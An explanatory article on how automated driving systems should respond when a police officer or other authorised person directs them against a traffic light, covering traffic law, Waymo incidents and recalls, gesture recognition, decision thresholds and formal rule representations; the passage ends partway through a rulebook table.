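# When a driverless car must break a traffic rule because a person tells it to: written rules, learned driving and human instruction

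## Traffic law, authorised people and driving software

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. It monitors the road, chooses a path, steers, accelerates and brakes. A car driven by an ADS must follow the same traffic rules as other cars. Most of these rules are easy to state, such as stopping at a red light. But traffic law also authorises some people, especially police officers, to direct traffic against the lights and signs, and drivers must follow their directions.

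A driverless car may be waiting at a red light when a police officer in the middle of the junction faces it and waves it through. A human driver would go, most likely without thinking about the law. The ADS cannot obey both the red light, which means stop, and the officer's signal, which means go.

### Why the officer outranks the light

The law settles this conflict in the officer's favour. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty concluded in Vienna, commits its parties to bringing their own rules of the road into line with it. Article 5 requires road users to comply with signs, lights and markings even where these seem to contradict other traffic regulations. Article 6 requires them to "promptly obey" authorised officials who are directing traffic, and gives the officials' instructions precedence over signs, lights, markings and traffic regulations, so a car that goes when an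 officer waves it on commits no offence.

US states write their own traffic law, and the Uniform Vehicle Code is a model for them to copy. Its last edition dates from 2000. After the body responsible for the code suspended operations in 2008, the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (NCUTCD, 2021) circulated an unchanged copy of the code's rules of the road as a base for later updates. Section 11-202 requires a driver facing a steady red light to stop at the line and stay there until an indication to proceed. Section 11-201 requires the driver to obey every official traffic-control device "unless otherwise directed by a police officer". California's *Vehicle Code section 21462* (Public.Law) has nearly the same clause and extends it to traffic officers.

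The treaty and the American codes reach the same result in different ways. Under the treaty, the duty to stop at red still applies to the car, but a higher-ranked instruction overrides it. In the American codes, an exception within the rule removes the duty. The difference matters to engineers, though not to human drivers, because an exception has to be written into every rule that an officer might contradict (the red light, the one-way street, the centre line), while an override needs only a single ranking that places the instruction above all of them. Developers face this choice whenever they write traffic rules as logic.

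The model code's exception also has a gap. It names only police officers, whereas section 11-103 forbids anyone to wilfully disobey lawful traffic directions from police officers, firefighters, flaggers at roadworks and uniformed adult school crossing guards who have legal authority over traffic. If a flagger waves a car past a red light, section 11-103 requires the driver to obey the flagger, but the section with the exception still requires the driver to stop. A court would presumably excuse the driver, but software that copied both sections literally would contain a contradiction. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Traffic-Control Devices*, a part of the state's vehicle code, avoids this problem because its exception covers uniformed police and any "appropriately attired" person with authority to direct traffic.

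A driver who stays put after an officer waves them on can be committing an offence. In Illinois, wilful refusal of a lawful traffic direction carries a mandatory fine of $150 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Obedience to police officers*. A driverless car has no driver to fine, but California's new rules let police cite the company for a moving violation, as Rodriguez reported in *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). It is unclear how a court would apply Illinois's "wilful" standard to a machine, since a car whose cameras never detected the officer has not refused anything in the ordinary sense.

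Rules for drivers may not apply to an ADS at all, since both the treaty and the model code define a driver as a person. (The model code counts firms and corporations as persons, so a company might qualify as the driver.) The treaty's parties partly addressed this problem by amending the treaty. Under the new Article 34 bis, printed in the UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), an ADS satisfies the requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver if it complies with technical regulations and with domestic law on its operation. The amended definitions, which the Dutch government website Overheid.nl (2022) reproduces, make "responding to events in the road traffic" part of what an ADS does. An officer's wave is surely such an event. Article 34 bis leaves the question of who is responsible for a wrong response to national law.

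### Orders, requests and necessity

A car can cross a stop line on red in three situations that are quite different in law. They look much the same to an onlooker, and discussions of driverless cars often confuse them.

In the red-light example, an authorised person (someone whose traffic directions the law requires drivers to obey) changes the car's legal duty from staying to going. An authorised person can also cancel the permission a signal gives drivers to go. John Leonard, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used to film his drives around Boston to collect moments that would be hard for artificial intelligence. Insurance Journal's *How to Get Autonomous Cars to Pull Over for Police* (2019) describes one in which an officer stepped into a busy intersection, blocked the oncoming traffic and let pedestrians cross against the light.

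Other people can give a driverless car instructions but have no such power. The owner may choose a setting, a passenger may ask the car to hurry, and a remote agent may tell it how to proceed. A remote agent is a company employee or contractor who responds remotely to the vehicle's queries. None of these roles appears among the authorised people in the codes above, so a passenger who is late for a train cannot authorise the car to run a red light. Under *Express Terms* (2026), January 2026 draft rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, a passenger may summon a car or enter a destination but has no part in operating it.

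Remote agents are the harder case, because the company has given them a role and its engineers have built the car to use their answers. Suppose the ADS is at a red light, cannot classify a figure in the junction and queries a remote agent. The agent looks at the camera feed and replies that the figure is a police officer waving the car on. The agent has reported a fact, but the authority to pass the red light comes from the officer. If there were no officer and the agent told the car to go, the car would still have to obey the light. The California DMV draft applies the same order of authority to heavy trucks by requiring remote staff to follow the directions of first responders and traffic control personnel when a truck with no driver on board needs a detour.

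A driver may also need to break a traffic rule when nobody has told them to. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) discusses human drivers who go through a red light to make way for an ambulance, although the rules require them to stop, and examines when an automated vehicle might likewise exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement. Some traffic laws include exceptions for necessity. The model code lets a driver cross the centre of the road when an obstruction makes it necessary, provided they yield to oncoming traffic. California's red-light statute excuses a driver who needs to avoid a collision or faces another emergency, in the same sentence that excuses obedience to an officer. The matching section of the model code has no such emergency exception for ordinary drivers. It does exempt emergency vehicles, but the exemption does not cover a driver making way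 for one.

Reed and colleagues point out that human drivers rely here on discretion, both their own and that of the police, who miss most small breaches and forgive many others. An automated vehicle records its speed and position, so every breach can be found. They would let it break a rule only if it compares the risk of complying with the risk of not complying and chooses the lower, a task they call "far from trivial". They want public bodies to define what the software should weigh, with input from citizens. But they also acknowledge the value of predictability. Other road users expect a car to stop at red, and a car that breaks the rule on its own calculation may surprise them. This is much less of a concern when an officer is directing the junction, since the other drivers should be watching the same officer.

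Whether a car can lawfully refuse an instruction depends on who gives it. The car breaks the law if it ignores an officer, but not if it ignores a passenger who tells it to run a red light. When the reason to break a rule is necessity, there is no instruction to refuse, so the judgement falls to the software and the people who built it unless the law involves a human. German law does this by having a supervisor approve a breach that the car proposes.

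### How the software gets from a wave to a movement

Perception is the part of an ADS that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings: what is there, where it is and how it is moving. The planner uses that description to choose the vehicle's next path and speed. In the California DMV draft, the "dynamic driving task" includes perception and planning, along with steering, braking and signalling, but not the choice of destination.

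At the junction, perception might detect a red light for the car's lane, an adult standing in the road, a dark uniform and a moving arm. The planner has several possible paths, such as staying behind the line or driving across. Engineers can give it a written rule, a requirement stated explicitly in the software, that discards any path crossing the line while the light is red. Such a rule is easy to inspect and test, but on its own it keeps the car at the line until the light changes, even if an officer is waving the car through. Engineers therefore have to add an exception or an override for officers, which works only if perception has labelled the figure as an officer and the arm movement as a signal to this car.

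The alternative to explicit rules is learned behaviour, which a model acquires from examples or feedback. If the training data contain enough drives in which people drove on when a police officer waved them through, the model may do the same without any code written about police.

Reed and colleagues doubt that either written rules or learning from examples is enough. Nobody can write rules in advance for every eventuality on the road, and no training set covers them all. A model that has copied the right behaviour also hasn't necessarily learned the reason for it, and cannot justify its action afterwards. The paper dates from 2021 and addresses systems that learn to drive from training cases alone, so its criticisms may not apply to later designs. But the problem of rare cases is directly relevant to the officer at the red light, because recorded driving contains a vast number of red lights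 where the right action was to wait and very few where an officer was waving traffic through.

An arrest in California in November 2018 shows that a car can drive competently and still be unable to take an order. According to Insurance Journal, a highway patrol officer came up beside a Tesla doing 70 miles per hour with its driver slumped at the wheel, and guessed that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was in control. (Autopilot required an alert human driver, so it was not an ADS in the sense used here.) Lights and sirens had no effect, so one patrol car held back the traffic behind while the officer pulled in front of the Tesla and slowed until both cars stopped. If the officer's guess was right, the software was responding to the patrol car as it would to any slower vehicle ahead, and the order to pull over never reached its planner.

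When the ADS cannot handle a scene, a company can have a person help remotely in two ways. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. In teleoperation, the person directly controls the steering, braking or acceleration. The California DMV draft requires remote drivers, but not remote assistants, to hold the right class of licence, and the department's adopted rules for deployed cars also keep the two roles separate.

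The remaining option is for the car to enter a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for when it cannot or should not continue. This is often the safe response to doubt. But a car that stays stopped when an officer is waving it on is disobeying the officer, and it may be blocking the lane the officer is trying to clear.

### Is this person authorised, what do they want, and is it safe to comply?

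Any design needs a way to resolve these three questions at the red light, whether through written rules, a learned model or a remote agent.

A person's authority to direct traffic is partly visible. Article 6 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* requires officials directing traffic to be easy to identify at a distance, by night as well as by day, which puts some of the burden of identification on the state. But a detector for police uniforms would miss many of the people whom drivers must obey. The Pennsylvania list in FindLaw's *Obedience to authorized persons directing traffic* includes a funeral director's staff during a funeral, drivers of certified escort vehicles, and employees whom a licensed private security company has trained in traffic control, which a camera cannot detect. Authority can also depend on place. Under the Code of Virginia, school crossing guards may control traffic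 at marked school crossings, and drivers must obey an authorised flagger who controls traffic into or through a temporary work zone. The software therefore has to determine where a person is standing as well as what they are wearing.

Working out what the person wants is difficult. The Convention recommends three gestures for national law: a raised arm, outstretched arms and a swinging red light. All three are signals to stop, so the treaty has no standard form for the wave in the example, which directs a driver through a red light. A raised arm does not require drivers to stop if they can no longer do so safely or are already on the intersection. Outstretched arms stop traffic that would cross their line, and the official may then lower them, so software that looked only at the arms' current position would lose the instruction. The model code requires flaggers at roadworks to follow a national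 manual, but the section sets no such standard for police officers. Zachary Doerzaph of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute told Insurance Journal that scenes with officers outside their vehicles could take up most of the development time. Human drivers recognise such scenes by subtle and varied cues, and acknowledge an officer's instructions with eye contact or a nod.

A car might have grounds to refuse an order for safety reasons. The model code covers only "lawful" orders, but this limit helps little because an officer can lawfully direct a car without having seen a cyclist. The treaty is even less clear, because Article 7 requires road users to avoid endangering people, Article 6 ranks officials above traffic regulations, and the text does not settle whether officials' directions also override the duty of care. Delaware's statute, in FindLaw's copy, states explicitly that the duty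 to obey an officer or flagger does not relieve a driver of the duty to drive with due regard for everyone's safety. If a cyclist is crossing the car's path when the officer waves, the car should wait a few seconds for the cyclist to clear the junction and then go. The Delaware provision does not specify how much danger would justify ignoring the officer altogether.

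## Waymo and the police officer directing traffic

In February 2019 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published a video of one of its vans crossing a junction where the traffic lights were not working and a police officer was directing traffic by hand. According to Brad Templeton's *Waymo shows off how it obeys a cop redirecting traffic* (2019), for years the most common slide in sceptical talks about driverless cars showed an officer directing traffic, with the question of how a car would ever handle that.

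### What the van did in 2019

The van was a Chrysler Pacifica. Glon, in *Waymo's self-driving prototype obeys a traffic cop's hand signals*, places the junction in Tempe, Arizona. The van slowed down, stopped before the junction and waited "for the officer signal that we can proceed", in the words of Waymo's caption, quoted in Leftlane News' *Waymo van successfully navigates intersection with broken traffic light*. Then it drove across.

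Next to the camera picture, the video shows how the software represented the scene. In *Watch a Self-Driving Car Obey Police Hand Signals*, Robitzki describes a virtual red wall across the road at the dead signal and a small prism standing for the officer. He took the wall to mean that the software treats a missing green light much like a red one.

The van behaved correctly, but it is unclear from the video how much the officer influenced its behavior. No red light was lit, so the officer wasn't contradicting one. A driver who reaches a dead signal with nobody directing traffic must stop, then go when the way is clear, roughly as at a four-way stop (a junction with a stop sign on every approach). A van that followed only that rule and treated the officer as a pedestrian to avoid would also have stopped, waited for a gap and gone.

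An anonymous commenter under Templeton's post made much the same argument. Before the van moved, the officer had waved, the cross traffic had cleared, and a car in the next lane was already halfway across the junction. Any of these might have prompted the van to go. Templeton answered that Waymo had no motive to lie and that its caption did mention waiting for the signal. He also assumed that the software was using many other clues and would be unlikely to go if the officer waved it into something. This is a reasonable defence of Waymo's honesty, but it does not answer the commenter's question of whether the wave was necessary for the van to go, sufficient, or neither.

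A better test needs a scene in which the officer and the ordinary rule require different things. The commenter proposed an officer who waves the car through dead signals without letting it stop. Another option is an officer who holds a car back at an empty junction, where a car following only the rule for dead signals would go. A third is an officer who waves a car past a lit red light. Glon writes, without giving a source, that the van obeyed the officer because it had already detected that there was no light where there should be one. If this is true, the software had an exception for dead signals, which is much narrower than the exception in traffic law, and the van might have stayed at a working red light even if an officer waved it through.

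Templeton later updated his post to say he had seen a report, which he was still trying to verify, that the van detected the hand signal but also waited for confirmation from Waymo's remote operations centre. The commenter thought this would explain the delay between the wave and the van's departure. If the report was right, a remote agent took part in the decision to act on the wave.

### A stop order that the software did not keep

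The best-documented failure came seven years later. On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One dealt with closed freeway lanes and the other with junctions where people direct the traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 4,488 vehicles in each, apparently the whole fleet. (A recall of this kind doesn't take cars off the road. The company sends them new software.)

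The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision on 8 May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which takes the date from Waymo's filing. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, describes what happened. A police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled the Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line. Vehicles crossing the junction then hid the officer from the car's sensors. Once the road ahead looked clear, the car moved off without the officer's permission and collided with another vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction. Waymo concluded that its software did not adequately maintain an instruction while the person who gave it was out of sight. The company linked no other collision to the fault.

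So the car recognised the gesture correctly and still disobeyed the officer. A traffic light shows its instruction continuously, so software that loses sight of it for a second can detect it again. An officer's gesture lasts a moment, but the instruction stays in force until the officer changes it. The *Convention on Road Traffic* allows officials to lower their arms after stopping traffic. The planner therefore needs a stored record that an officer is holding the car at this junction, and conditions for deleting that record.

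Those conditions are hard to choose. If the car may go only when it sees the officer wave, it will stay at the line after the officer has walked back to the patrol car and the traffic lights are working again. If it may go when the junction is empty, the May collision can happen again. A human driver in this position leans to one side, watches what the other drivers do and waits a bit longer.

Waymo finished the software update on 6 November, almost six months after the collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, puts the first updates in mid-September and mentions talks between NHTSA and Waymo about manual traffic control. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway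 lanes*, a Waymo spokesperson called the two recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". But an update may not fix the fault. NHTSA is also examining why Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses, in most cases after the company had reported that problem as fixed.

A video from the San Francisco Bay Area comes closer to a conflict between a traffic light and an officer, but the evidence is weaker. BroBible's *California Driver Films Waymo Trying To Make A Left Turn* describes a TikTok clip in which a Waymo waits to turn left with a green arrow while police appear to have stopped the traffic and to be directing it. After a few seconds the car creeps into the junction towards a stream of oncoming cars. An officer walks up to it, and it reverses to where it started. BroBible gives no date for the incident and no reply from Waymo. It suggests that passing cars may have hidden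 the officers, leading the software to follow the green arrow. That would resemble the May collision, but nobody has established the cause.

An officer's directions override a green light as well as a red one, so some viewers were legally wrong to defend the car because it had a green arrow. Another viewer more usefully asked why all the cross traffic was running the red light. When a whole stream of cars drives through what should be a red light, the most likely explanation is that someone is directing them. Software could use this clue even if no officer is visible.

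Waymo has also reported a case in which one of its cars obeyed an officer. On 20 November 2026, the day after Waymo filed the recalls, the car inched forward at a Phoenix crash scene when police tape fell to the road in front of it. An officer stepped in front of the car and signalled for it to stop, and it did, according to the company's account in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*. Like the 2019 video, this is weak evidence that the car understood the signal, because a driverless car should stop for anyone who steps in front of it.

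### From body joints to a command

Waymo confirmed to the British site that published *TikTok user @johnnyromano3 captures moment Waymo robotaxi is confused by traffic cop* that it uses "advanced machine learning" to teach its cars how to react to police hand signals. Glon reports that the work began in 2016 with cyclists' arm signals. These are easier to use safely than an officer's signals, which change what the car is allowed to do. A cyclist holds out an arm to signal a turn, and the software can treat this as one more clue about where the bicycle will go.

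A common method in gesture recognition research first detects each person in the camera image and tracks them from frame to frame. A separate model then estimates each person's keypoints, the positions of body landmarks such as shoulders, elbows, wrists and hips. With 17 keypoints in three dimensions, each frame becomes 51 numbers. Two seconds of movement at ten frames a second come to 1,020 numbers, far fewer than the pixels in a single image.

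The software usually expresses these positions relative to the hips and scales them by body size, so that a tall officer nearby and a short one further off produce similar patterns. But it also has to keep the direction in which the person is facing, because the same wave may be meant for a different lane. A classifier then takes the whole sequence and gives each possible command a score, such as stop, go or no command. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

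$$P(k)=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score for command $k$, and the sum runs over all the commands.

The sequence matters because a single frame is often ambiguous. An officer with a raised forearm may be holding traffic back or may be halfway through beckoning it on, and only the movement before and after distinguishes the two. Wrist and elbow keypoints also don't show which way a palm is facing or where the officer is looking, and they can miss the instruction when a flagger at roadworks hardly moves and uses a sign on a pole.

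Wiederer and colleagues built an early public dataset for this task in *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). It has 250 sequences, each 16 to 90 seconds long, of several actors performing traffic gestures. They trained eight kinds of neural network to label the gesture at every time step. These included recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and graph networks, which use the connections between joints. The networks received three-dimensional skeletons as input, so the test was about classifying movement and left out much of what makes a real junction difficult, such as finding the officer behind a van in the rain.

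More recent work has tried vision-language models, which take images or video and answer in words. These models are trained on an enormous variety of scenes, so they might recognise an unusual gesture that no traffic dataset contains. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested this without training the models on the task. They made two small datasets, one of acted gestures and one of gestures recorded in real traffic. The gestures included commands such as stop and reverse, and informal signals such as hailing a car. They asked the models to describe each gesture and compared the answers with experts' captions. They also measured how well the gestures could be classified.

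The models classified gestures poorly, scoring from 0.14 to 0.39 on the F1 measure, which combines missed gestures and false detections and has a maximum of 1. The baseline that used the experts' captions reached only 0.70, so the categories were hard to separate even from a good description. The average similarity between the models' descriptions and the experts' stayed below 0.59. These results are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now, because general-purpose models have improved much since early 2025 and a developer would train a model on traffic gestures before putting it in a car. Still, they suggest that a model's ability to describe street scenes fluently doesn't mean it can interpret an officer's gestures.

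An F1 score is also the wrong measure for deciding whether a car may act on a gesture. It doesn't weight the dangerous mistake of reading "stop" as "go" more heavily than the merely annoying one of reading "go" as "stop". A developer would need a separate rate for each mistake, measured with officers at different distances, in the dark and partly hidden.

Some orders involve no gesture. On 6 November 2026, the day Waymo finished its update, California Highway Patrol officers were slowing freeway traffic by driving in front of it, and they had to block a Waymo that tried to pass, as Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports. Keypoints would not have helped the Waymo recognise this order, because the officers gave it through their driving.

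### Telling an officer from a bystander

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens when a person who isn't a police officer waves the car through a red light. Even if the car recognises the wave perfectly, it should stay where it is, because the person has no authority to direct traffic. The wave may still be useful information, for instance when a passer-by warns drivers about broken glass, but it does not permit anyone to cross the stop line.

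Clothing is an unreliable sign that someone has authority to direct traffic. Many people wear high-visibility jackets, including road workers who aren't directing anybody, and some states give authority to people without police uniforms. Position and behaviour are better clues. Someone who stands in the middle of a junction, faces the traffic and repeats large, deliberate movements is probably directing it. A patrol car with flashing lights at the kerb or a row of cones makes this more likely. The best evidence may be how other drivers respond. If they stop when the person raises a hand and go when the person waves, people who can see the scene well have already accepted the person's authority.

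Software can combine such clues by multiplying odds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five adults standing in a junction is an authorised person directing traffic, so the odds are 1 to 4. A high-visibility jacket is 20 times as common among authorised people as among the others, so seeing one raises the odds to 5 to 1. Cross traffic is 50 times as likely to stop at the person's hand signal if the person is authorised, so if it stops, the odds rise to 250 to 1, a probability of 0.996. A patrol car with its lights on is ten times as likely to be there if the person is authorised, so seeing one as well raises the odds to 2,500 to 1, a probability of 0.9996.

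The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent given whether the person has authority, and real clues often aren't. At roadworks, jackets, cones and slow traffic appear together whether or not the man in the road is a flagger. Software that counts them as separate evidence will be too confident. A learned model doesn't need anyone to write down the odds, but it can pick up the same error from its training data.

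Someone could also impersonate an officer to mislead a car. When a reader raised this, Templeton replied that human drivers would be fooled too. He suspected that if only the car was fooled, the drivers behind it would honk and the noise would probably bring in the operations centre. That works if the car has wrongly stopped, but the honking comes too late if it has wrongly driven into the junction.

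Companies can also reduce the problem by teaching officers what the cars respond to. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person, at over 150 agencies. But human drivers have never had to train the people who direct them, and the cars also encounter crossing guards, flaggers and funeral escorts.

### How sure the car has to be

Whether a probability of 0.996 is enough depends on how bad the possible mistakes are. Let $p$ be the probability that an authorised person is permitting this car to go. Let $C_g$ be the loss from going when the car does not have permission, and $C_w$ the loss from waiting when it does. A correct decision has zero loss.

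If the car goes, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)C_g$. If it waits, it is wrong with probability $p$, and the expected cost is $pC_w$. Going is the better choice when

$$(1-p)C_g < pC_w$$

Adding $pC_g$ to both sides gives $C_g < p(C_g+C_w)$, and therefore

$$p > \frac{C_g}{C_g+C_w}$$

If the car goes when it should wait, it may cause a serious collision, while waiting when it should go usually causes a delay. Suppose, for illustration, that the first mistake has a penalty of 1000 and the second a penalty of 1. The car should then go only if $p$, the probability that going is right, exceeds 1000/1001, or about 0.999, so it should wait if $p$ is 0.996.

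Suppose the software correctly puts $p$ at 0.99 in 1,000 scenes. The car waits in all of them, so it disobeys a genuine order in 990 and avoids wrongly entering the junction in the other ten. With these penalties, waiting is clearly better (990 against 10,000). But a human driver who hesitated would lower the window and ask, and traffic law has no clause that lets a driver ignore an officer's wave because they were only 99% sure about it.

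The threshold depends on the situation. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car, the loss from waiting wrongly might be 50 instead of 1, and $p$ then needs to exceed only about 0.95. If the car can see that the junction is empty and creeps across at walking pace, the loss from going wrongly might be 100, and the threshold falls to 0.99. Waiting is a good choice at first, because the car loses very little in two more seconds and may see the officer wave again. After a minute, the loss from the delay is large and the officer is probably annoyed. The formula also leaves out the option of asking a remote agent, which is attractive when $p$ is just below the threshold.

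$p$ depends on three judgements: that the person is authorised, that the gesture means "go" and is meant for this car, and that the instruction is still in force. If the software assigns each a probability of 99.9%, given that the ones before it hold, then $p$ is $0.999^3$, or about 0.997, and the car still waits. Each probability would have to be about 99.97% for $p$ to pass the threshold. In the May collision, the car had read the officer's signal correctly, and the mistake was about whether the instruction still applied.

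A classifier's output isn't automatically a probability in this sense. A developer has to check that when the software outputs 0.999, it is wrong about once in 1,000 cases, and this takes a lot of data. If the true error rate were exactly one in 1,000, the software would still have about a 5% chance of getting 3,000 independent scenes all right, so a flawless record over 3,000 scenes with people directing traffic would only just support the claim that the error rate is below one in 1,000.

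## Traffic rules written as logic, with exceptions and priorities

Even when a car's perception system correctly detects a police officer waving it through a red light, the planner needs a rule for how to respond. Engineers can add an exception to the red-light rule for police directions, or they can leave that rule unchanged and give the officer's directions higher priority.

Dutch traffic law uses both exceptions and priorities. Drivers must keep as far right as possible, except on motorways in a traffic jam. Article 82 requires road users to follow the directions of authorised officials, and Article 84 gives those directions priority over signs and rules. Another article forbids drivers to block a junction. If an officer orders a car to stop in the middle of one, the driver must stop because of Article 84, even though the article on junctions doesn't mention officers.

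Logicians call such rules defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn their conclusions. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added. A program that contained "if the light is red, stop" and "if an officer waves, go" as classical rules would derive both commands when an officer waved the car through a red light, with no way to choose between them.

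For a fixed set of rules, a program can translate a ranking into exceptions. The duty to keep right, for example, becomes a duty to keep right unless there is a motorway traffic jam or an official directs otherwise. The program also adds the exception for officials to the traffic-jam rule and every other rule that officials outrank. The ranked version stays close to the legal text, so a lawyer can check it, while the translated version is longer but lets an engineer see from a single rule when it applies.

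### The officer as an exception

Temporal logic is a notation for statements whose truth changes over time. Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, used a version called metric temporal logic, which can include time limits, to write down Germany's red-light rule. With shorter names and an added exception for the officer, their rule becomes:

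$$G\big((\text{atJunction}\wedge\text{redLight}\wedge\neg\,\text{directedToGo})\Rightarrow(\text{behindLine}\wedge\text{stopped})\big)$$

$G$ stands for "globally" and means that the statement in the brackets must be true at every moment. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", and $\Rightarrow$ means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". The words are predicates, which are statements about the scene that are true or false at a given moment. So the formula requires the car to be stationary behind the stop line whenever it is at a junction, the light is red and no authorised person is directing it to go.

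Each predicate needs a definition in terms of measurements. In Manas and Paschke's version, a car has stopped if its speed is within 0.1 metres per second of zero, and the stop line is in front of it if the line is in the same lane and at most one metre away. The predicate $\text{directedToGo}$ has no such short definition, because evaluating it requires recognising an officer and interpreting the gesture.

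The exception also does less than it seems to. When $\text{directedToGo}$ is true, the left side is false, and the formula is satisfied whatever the car does, including staying where it is. The officer's wave has removed the duty to stop without creating a duty to go. That takes a second rule:

$$G\big(\text{directedToGo}\Rightarrow F_{[0,5]}\,\text{crossing}\big)$$

$F$ means "at some moment in the future", and the subscript limits this to the next five seconds. The five-second limit is invented, as the *Convention on Road Traffic* says only "promptly". This rule needs its own exception for when a cyclist is in the way.

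Manas and Paschke's published formula has the same gap, which is easy to introduce and hard to notice even in a single line of logic. Their exception is for an emergency vehicle coming up behind, rather than for an officer. At a red light, the car must either be stationary behind the line or cross it with a priority vehicle behind. A car that stays put and blocks an ambulance meets the first condition, so it complies with the formula, even though they describe this behaviour as a violation. Their software may have another rule that covers this case, since they left out some details for brevity.

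The notation is good at stating what the car has to remember. In the Waymo collision of May 2026, the car stopped for an officer, lost sight of him and drove on. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use a related logic with an operator $S$, for "since". With it, the missing rule is short:

$$G\big((\neg\,\text{released}\;S\;\text{toldToStop})\Rightarrow\text{behindLine}\big)$$

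The left side is true if an officer told the car to stop at some past moment and nobody has released it since, whether or not the officer is still visible. An engineer still has to define $\text{released}$, which is the hard part. The wave to go must also stay in effect after the officer's arm drops. Otherwise the first formula would immediately require a car halfway across the junction to be behind the line.

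Manas and Paschke tested two exceptions: crossing the stop line at a red light to make way for an emergency vehicle, and staying stopped at a green light because a pedestrian is on the crossing. Recorded driving contains few such scenes, so they adapted scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection. For each exception, they compared a drive that took account of it with one that did not. Their software checked the recorded path once per simulated second and took about 2.7 seconds on average to evaluate a rule. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 37 metres in that time. They say this may be too slow for live use and suggest running the check only when something like an emergency vehicle appears. It is fast enough for checking recorded drives.

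### Exceptions and excuses

Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, separate hard constraints, explicit exceptions, and reasons for violating a rule. A single "unless" can obscure the differences between them. They worked with the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions, such as Rule 171, which requires drivers to stop before the solid white line at a junction with a stop sign. They wrote such rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program translates into the programming language Prolog, and then added the condition that no exception exists for the vehicle.

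One exception is for emergency vehicles, and another is for vehicles with a "justification", a goal such as getting a patient to hospital. A car with a justification still violates the rule. A camera may detect the violation, and a separate program called the validator, which acts as a police officer or judge, evaluates the car's reasons and decides whether to impose a penalty.

An officer's wave belongs with the explicit exceptions. A car that follows it breaks no rule, so nobody needs to judge its reasons afterwards. Making way for an ambulance is harder to classify. Manas and Paschke treat crossing the stop line at a red light to do so as a permitted exception, citing German law and the *Convention on Road Traffic*. Sartor and Wyner, writing about Britain, count it among the situations where the law may be unclear or dangerous to follow strictly, and list the need to let an emergency vehicle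 pass as a possible mitigating circumstance. One program could therefore classify the movement as lawful and another as a violation with a good excuse. Engineers who copied the first program for use in Britain would build in a legal claim that might be wrong.

Sartor and Wyner's treatment of excuses is the weakest part of their design. The printed code accepts any justification as an exception, and they say they haven't yet formally defined how a car's goal relates to its actions. Each car has a stock of penalty points, and it may break a rule only if it has enough left to cover the penalty. A car in a hurry may then speed, or drive through a junction without stopping, if it sees nobody it could hit. The system therefore deducts points for these acts instead of prohibiting them. They ran the system in two simulators, NetLogo and CARLA, but call it a proof of concept and give no performance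 figures.

### Ranking the rules

The second method leaves "stop at red" without any exceptions. Andrea Censi and his colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer, called their version a rulebook. Their paper, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), defines a rule as a function that assigns a number to a possible course of events, including the car's own path and the movements of everyone in the scene. The number is zero if the course of events complies with the rule, and higher the worse the violation.

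They recommend choosing these numbers with violations in mind. If a speed-limit rule scores 0 below 45 kilometres per hour and 1 above it, the planner will not favour a brief breach over a long one. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they score the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can.

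A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking. One rule can outrank another, two can have equal rank, or the engineers can leave a pair unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives avoiding collisions and using turn signals correctly as a pair with an obvious order. Path $x$ is at least as good as path $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less.

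The example of the officer at the red light needs four rules, which are, from highest to lowest priority, to avoid collisions, obey the officer, stop at red, and make progress. In the simplest scoring, a path gets 1 for each rule it breaks and 0 for each rule it keeps.

| Rule, highest rank first | Wait at the line | Go, junction clear | Go, cross traffic coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 0 | 0 | 1 |
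| Obey the officer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop at red | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Make progress | 1 | 0 | 0 |

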